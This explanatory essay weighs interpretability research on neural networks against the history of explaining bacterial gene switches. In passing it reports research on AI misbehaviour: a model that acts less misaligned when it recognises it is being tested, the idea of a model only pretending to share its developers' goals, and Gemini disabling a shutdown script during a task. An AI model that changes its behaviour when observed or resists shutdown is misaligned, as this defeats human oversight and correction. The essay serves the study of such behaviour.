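For small networks, researchers can define the behaviour to be explained more precisely than a biologist usually can, because they choose the task and can check every answer. This is much harder for language models, and even a careful test may measure the wrong thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with its developers' intentions. The rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

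The condition about timescales barely applies to neural networks. Modellers of gene switches can average over the fast binding steps. A transformer calculates each layer once, in order, and nothing has to settle, so its result can be calculated exactly but there is no fast process to average over. The clearest separation of timescales is between training and use. During use, the weights stay fixed while the activations change, much as a gene's sequence stays the same while proteins come and go. ARC's method for random networks instead gets its simplification from the large number of neurons in a layer, whose combined effect roughly follows a bell curve.

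Networks can be copied more exactly than any organism. Two laboratories with the same file have the same network, but their strains of *E. coli* may respond differently to lactose. GPT-2 small has become something like a laboratory organism, and in 2026 Gong's and Ahmad's groups both tested their ideas on a circuit in it that others had described in 2022. But networks trained separately are not identical, even when they learn the same task, as the different algorithms for modular addition show. Companies also keep the weights of most leading commercial models private, so outsiders cannot build on the research done inside those companies.

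### Can training supply the missing conditions?

Researchers can train a network to have simpler circuits, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse transformers, an option biologists rarely have. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, says that circuits in these models need only about six neurons and channels (subdivisions of attention heads) for behaviours roughly as complex as the one in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 circuit uses over two dozen heads of 64 channels each, and the account of it leaves out the model's ordinary neurons.

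The post also reports that a neuron or connection chosen at random from a sparse model is usually much harder to interpret than one from a circuit the researchers had isolated. Training can therefore improve the units and reduce the number of parts without making the whole model interpretable.

This success shows that a network can do a task in a way that people can follow, but not that a dense network does it that way. When Müller-Hill's group simplified the lac operon, they kept its natural parts, and modellers could reuse those parts' binding energies when they returned to the full operon. However, a sparse transformer trained from scratch shares no weights with the dense model it is meant to explain. OpenAI tries to connect the two by training bridges between them, and the post suggests using these bridges to explain how an existing model handles one narrow range of inputs.

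### The case for full understanding

Researchers who want to explain networks completely think the main mistake has been to start with models that are too large. ARC says the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so researchers are unlikely to explain models with billions of weights if they cannot explain models with a few hundred. A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes fully understanding one-layer models before moving to two layers.

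The post gives two reasons for wanting complete explanations. First, some hypotheses about a model predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model that shares its developers' goals and one that only pretends to may answer every question alike, so people could tell them apart only by their internal workings. Second, a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. The author argues that progress is measurable, although every existing technique currently scores zero on the strictest tests.

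One commenter replies that full understanding is probably unattainable. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but self-repair and parts that oppose the main signal made this difficult in practice.

The whole project depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The assumption would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true and ask others to prove or refute it.

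These authors don't base their case on gene switches, but the history of simple repression, which Phillips and colleagues extended step by step from one operator and one promoter, supports it. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook urge AI researchers to follow biology more generally by applying the discovery strategies of the life sciences, because studying a system piecemeal does not reveal how it works as a whole.

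However, starting small worked for promoters partly because *E. coli* reuses the same kinds of parts, as the survey by Ireland and colleagues showed. The OpenAI researcher expects recurring patterns in networks too, and thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach people a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. If the patterns in tiny networks don't appear in larger ones, the comparison with promoters is much weaker.

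### The case for partial goals

Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition work and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer has complete explanation as his main goal. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he suggested that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be useful if combined with other safety methods. His team announced its change of direction a few months later. It said that progress towards full explanation had been disappointing, that existing techniques work poorly on large models carrying out long tasks, and that researchers can easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress.

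The team's experience with sparse autoencoders illustrates the last point. Researchers spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but it was unclear what a better score meant. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they expected detectors built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this proved mostly false. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task in advance, starting with the simplest method and checking progress every few weeks.

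They applied this to a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. While working through maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have stopped it before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

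Critics in the comments object that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have named the applications of their work in advance. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already prefer to. It doesn't claim the ambitious goal is impossible.

The history of gene switches supports both sides, although the post doesn't make this comparison. Engineers used the lac promoter long before anyone could calculate its output. But Monod took about twenty years to get from a puzzle about bacterial growth to the operon, and someone who had to justify that work by its applications might not have started it. He did have the quick feedback that the team recommends, since he could measure the enzyme whenever he changed the sugar.

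### The case against taking networks apart

Hendrycks and Hiscott think both kinds of researcher overestimate what they can learn from a network's small parts. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and biologists would make no progress by starting from subatomic particles. Hendrycks and Hiscott think scientists do better to study such systems at a higher level, so they favour methods that find and change patterns of activity across many neurons.

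Their strongest argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, people could have built a much smaller model. The omissions are likely to include the rare cases where a model is most dangerous. They also point to the poor record of past attempts to explain networks. In 2020, for instance, researchers found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results even after they replaced layers of the network with random values.

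The claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists findings about networks' internal workings that led to better models, including image-recognition transformers. The Sonnet 4.5 case is also a practical success, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly say it supports their view, because Anthropic's researchers changed a broad pattern of activity without tracing a circuit.

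The essay's biological comparison does not apply to the gene switches, because nobody explained the lac operon from subatomic particles. Biologists worked with genes, proteins and binding sites, and from these they could derive properties of the whole system, such as phage lambda's memory. A system can therefore be explained from its parts when the parts are described at a suitable level.

Lambda's choice of fate after infection and the larger networks that MacLeod and Nersessian describe support the critics better, because modellers cannot yet calculate either reliably. No one has a paragraph-long explanation of the whole of *E. coli* either. The formula for simple repression fits on one line because it answers one question about one gene, and because almost everything else in the cell cancels out. Much less cancels out in a neural network where backup components respond to each deletion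 and most neurons connect to most others.
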